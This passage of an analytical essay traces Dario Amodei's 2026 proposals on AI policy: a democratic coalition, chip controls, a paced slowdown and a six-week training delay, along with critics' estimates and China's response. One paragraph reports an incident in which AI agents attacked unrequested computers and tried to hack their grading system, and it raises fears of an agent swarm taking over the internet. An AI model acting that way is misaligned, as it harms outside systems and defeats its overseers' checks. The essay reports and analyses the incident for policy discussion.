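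Amodei changed the conditions for joining the coalition. In 2024 countries would receive the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. In 2026 they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against abuse by their own governments. A state that was not a full democracy might meet these conditions, but China could not without giving up much of its surveillance. On a strict reading, the United States would not yet qualify either, because one of the safeguards Amodei wants is a ban on the government buying people's data in bulk from private companies, which American law currently allows.

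Fudan University in Shanghai published a summary that put this coalition at the centre of the essay's international proposals. Amodei's acknowledgements show how close he was to the American researchers who share the idea. He thanked Jason Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* with two others, for commenting on drafts.

In June Amodei did not propose slowing AI down. He wrote only that more aggressive rules might become necessary, perhaps soon.

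### September: slowing down without losing the lead

The first sign of a change came in July, when employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They feared that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that research, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and Jack Clark signed the statement and that Anthropic endorsed it.

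On September 12 Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

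His plan had three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

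Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2017, he had similarly told Rob Wiblin that the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. The proposal was new, but he had held the reason for its timing since at least 2017.

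Chip controls determine how large the slowdown can be. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical essay, reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because China would pass them if they slowed by more. Amodei therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and restrict Chinese use of data centres in other countries. He had been less worried about such use in early 2025.

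His own company's figures show why he needs both halves of the plan. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in July Chhabra had put the American lead at only six to nine months. If S is the length of the slowdown and L is the lead, tighter controls would have to delay China by a further

d = S − L

months merely to keep the two sides level. A one-year slowdown would need a further delay of 3 to 6 months, and a two-year slowdown 15 to 18. Stopping distillation might supply some of this. Otherwise China has to slow down too, which is the purpose of the third step.

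Amodei's case for denying China the lead changed little. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world", and attributed the same view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He argued that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", and that if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. The claim about American companies fits poorly with his reason for writing the essay, which was that American AI had got out of hand.

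Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a better model would lead to military domination when drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey governments when he writes about China, despite warning elsewhere that it may obey nobody. That accusation is unfair, because Amodei considered both cases. The question about factories is better, but it offers the United States little reassurance because manufacturing is China's greatest strength.

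The slowdown also conflicts with a hope Amodei expressed in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, that a temporary American lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. By November 2026 he considered the extreme form of this, in which models build their successors with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". Democracies that follow his advice would be holding back one of the things he had hoped would keep them ahead.

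### What a six-week delay spends

In the November essay, Amodei went beyond proposals and said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

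In the example Amodei gave ChinaTalk, the United States spent six months of a two-year lead on safety. The six-week delay would be a modest start if it delayed powerful AI by six weeks, but it probably does not. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model of the effect the next day. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run starts in January, it can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime and make up most of the lost time.

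A delay of two to three days is between a ninetieth and a sixtieth of the six months in Amodei's example. It also doesn't necessarily reduce America's lead over China, because that lead depends on whichever American company is in front. If OpenAI or Google is level with Anthropic and keeps going, America's lead stays the same, and Anthropic only loses ground to its American rivals. Investors do not seem to have expected it to lose much. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

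The six weeks may still be useful. A model that Anthropic trains with better security is harder to steal, and theft could erase America's whole lead. But this benefit is limited to one model at one company, and it does not give the rest of the world time to prepare.

The waiting periods would do more. Lifland's group estimated how far they would push back two milestones if the companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

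| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the law generously assumes that it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, they show which of Amodei's proposals would substantially shorten the lead. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would cut a US lead of six to nine months to between 1 and 5.5 months. The voluntary measures would cause so little delay that his support for them hardly shows whether he would accept such a reduced lead.

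Olle Häggström, another critic, had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

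Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as he could without losing while trying to slow China down. That last resort is very close to what Amodei recommends from the start. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

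### Beijing's reply and the summit

China responded to the September essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), whose headline, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, summarizes the reaction. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The News International reported in *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) that the foreign ministry also objected, and summed up its complaint as an accusation of fearmongering. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet within days and discuss AI.

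The sharpest Chinese criticism was about the plan's logic. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei admits pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to cut China off from chips, computing power and models and openly seeks to widen the American lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter from a freelance policy adviser, focused more on his language. The writer thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though the writer concedes that the study did not cover political leaders.

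Even if the essay did hinder the talks, they still produced a small achievement. The White House announced steps that month, around Xi's state visit, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded this in a footnote in November. Blog posts by company executives probably matter less to either president than chip sales do, and nobody can know whether a friendlier essay would have helped the two governments do more.

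Xiang's objection is harder to dismiss. Rivals can negotiate while one withholds technology from the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, when the West had been restricting exports to the Soviet bloc for more than twenty years. But the Soviets had roughly caught up in missiles by then, whereas Amodei wants to negotiate with a China that is behind, and to keep it short of chips after it signs. He can offer an American slowdown and a smaller risk of losing control of AI, but he rules out supplying the chips that Beijing would presumably ask for first.

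He would reply that a weaker rival has more reason to settle, and that a lead is useful even if the rival refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to people who say that caution would hand victory to China. The answer is that America has other ways to restrain China, and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. These other ways include three bills on chips that Anthropic was already supporting in Congress. The argument for using the lead to take precautions is the stronger half of his case, because a country that is ahead can do so without anybody's permission, while an agreement also needs Beijing to trust people who say openly that they want to stay ahead of it.

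Some Chinese engineers reason much as Amodei does. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he held back, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. An American lead would not reassure someone who thinks this way, however carefully America used it.

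Leavy (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objecting to Amodei's asking democracies to slow down at all. By Amodei's own rule, Leavy would be right about any slowdown longer than the democracies' lead, so it matters a great deal whether that lead is six months or two years.

### The seven claims in 2026

The table compares the 2026 essays with the strategy of October 2024.

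| Claim | In the essays of 2026 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A full argument in January, and a warning of "grave danger" in September | Constant, with better reasons |
| Lead | Democracies must stay ahead, and the lead limits how far they can slow down | Constant |
| Denial | Also covers data centres and remote access | Constant, and stricter |
| Speed | Companies must slow down, but by no more than the lead | Much weaker |
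| Coalition | Members share chips and must reject AI-powered repression | Constant, with new conditions |
| Military superiority | Democracies should "match and outclass" autocracies, within limits | Constant, with new limits |
| Final bargain | Safety agreements with China while the competition continues | Weaker |

Amodei still wants democracies to move fast enough to stay in front. But in 2024 "scaling quickly" was part of the strategy, and in 2026 he treated the pace of American progress as a danger in itself. He said he changed his mind because of the acceleration since the summer and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Neither reason concerns China. The date of this shift and the reasons for it are clearer than those of any other change in his position since 2017.

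Amodei's 2026 essays made the final bargain with adversaries smaller and allowed it to come earlier. In his 2024 plan, the coalition would first isolate its adversaries, who would then give up competing in return for the benefits of AI. In June 2026 he still hoped that everyone might join, but expected to "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed committed to repression. In September he wanted to coordinate with such governments on safety, and wrote that his three steps need not come strictly in order, so an agreement no longer had to wait until China had conceded the race.

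The autumn essays also differ on Anthropic's origins. In September Amodei wrote that he and his co-founders had weighed the risks and benefits of AI since the company's beginning, and that one reason for building it was that abstaining would put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Eleven weeks later he explained the founding by the hope of securing AI's benefits and reducing its risks, both by building it carefully and by leading other companies to do the same. He mentioned authoritarian states only when describing his current beliefs. The second account fits Anthropic's founding texts much better, because they don't give keeping AI from authoritarian powers as a reason for building it.

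The January limits on democracies and the warning about AI companies have no counterpart in the 2024 strategy or the 2023 testimony. Binding rules and a slowdown are new compared with the 2024 strategy, but he had raised both with the Senate in July 2023. The autumn essays of 2026 are closer to that testimony than to the 2024 essay in which he named the entente strategy.
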